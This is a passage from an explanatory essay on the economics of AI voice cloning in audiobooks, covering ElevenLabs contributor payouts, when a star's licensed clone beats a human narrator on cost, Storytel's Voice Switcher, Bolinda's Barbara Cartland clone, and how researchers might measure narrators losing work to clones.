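The typical contributor has probably earned much less than the $1,100 average. In a common rough model for platforms like this, the item ranked r earns 1/r as much as the most popular one. If 10,000 voices shared $11 million this way, the top 100 would have earned 53% of it, and the median voice about $225. ElevenLabs has not published the real distribution, so these figures are only illustrative.

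The average has other problems. Some voices had been in the library for years and others for days. One person may own several voices, and customers use them for advertisements and videos as well as books. The number of voices is also uncertain. Publishers Weekly put the library at 1,000 voices in February 2026, with a goal of 6,000, but that may have been a smaller selection for audiobooks. If it were the whole library, the average would be about $11,000.

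Payments for voice clones can't make up for lost narration work unless they go to the narrators who lost it. Someone with a pleasant voice and no audiobook experience can earn them by contributing a clone, while a narrator who refuses to be cloned receives no payment.

### What a famous voice changes

*The Odyssey* itself probably cost no narrator a job, so the worry is about what happens if other publishers start using stars' clones. A star's clone could bring in more money than an anonymous AI voice, but the publisher also has to pay for it. Take the ten-hour novel again, with $150 of production costs and a fee of F for the star. The clone is more profitable than a human narrator when

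extra income from the star > F − $3,850

At a fee of $50,000, the star has to bring in $46,150 more than the narrator would. Very few books could earn that much extra, since the average American audiobook brings in about $3,240 a year. If the fee is below $3,850, however, the star's clone is cheaper than the narrator even if it attracts no extra listeners. Whether Ballerini's prediction holds therefore depends mainly on how stars license their voices. Ordinary narrators have little to fear from stars who charge for each book. A licence for a whole catalogue threatens them far more, because a fee of $1 million spread over 10,000 books is only $100 per book.

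Weber reports that Storytel, the largest audiobook streaming service in the Nordic countries, already has a feature called Voice Switcher that lets people replace a book's human narrator with one of three AI voices or a clone of the popular Swedish actor and narrator Stefan Sauk. The human narrator has already recorded the book by then, but if most people switch to Sauk's clone, the publisher may decide not to pay for a human narrator next time. At least one audiobook company refuses to let platforms alter its recordings in this way, according to Publishers Weekly's *Heard Around the World* (2025).

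Between 68% and 72% of Audible's listeners in the EU search for books read by their favourite narrators, so an AI clone of a popular narrator's voice could take work from other narrators.

The Australian company Bolinda plans to use a cloned celebrity voice in a way that should create work for narrators. It is cloning the voice of the romance novelist Barbara Cartland, who died in 2000, in partnership with her estate. The clone will speak only at the beginning and end of each audiobook, and human narrators will read the novels. Cartland wrote 723 novels, and only a handful had audio editions before the deal. If Bolinda recorded 100 more at ten hours each, narrators paid $200 an hour would earn $200,000 in total. Some fans called the idea "creepy" and "gross".

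By December 2026, there were few other commercial examples apart from the recordings that use Garland's, Olivier's and Edward Herrmann's voices. The Herrmann recordings come closest to taking work from narrators, because a living narrator could have done the same jobs.

Direct substitution would be easiest to see in long series. If a human narrated the first six volumes and a clone narrates the seventh, the publisher clearly thought the series was worth a narrator's fee, so it would probably have recorded the seventh without AI. Sales might have fallen since, or the narrator might have retired or died, but a researcher could check both. Counting such switches across a few thousand series, separately for anonymous and famous voices, would test Ballerini's prediction much better than AI's share of revenue does. Storytel could also help by publishing how often its customers choose Sauk's clone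 over a book's human narrator.
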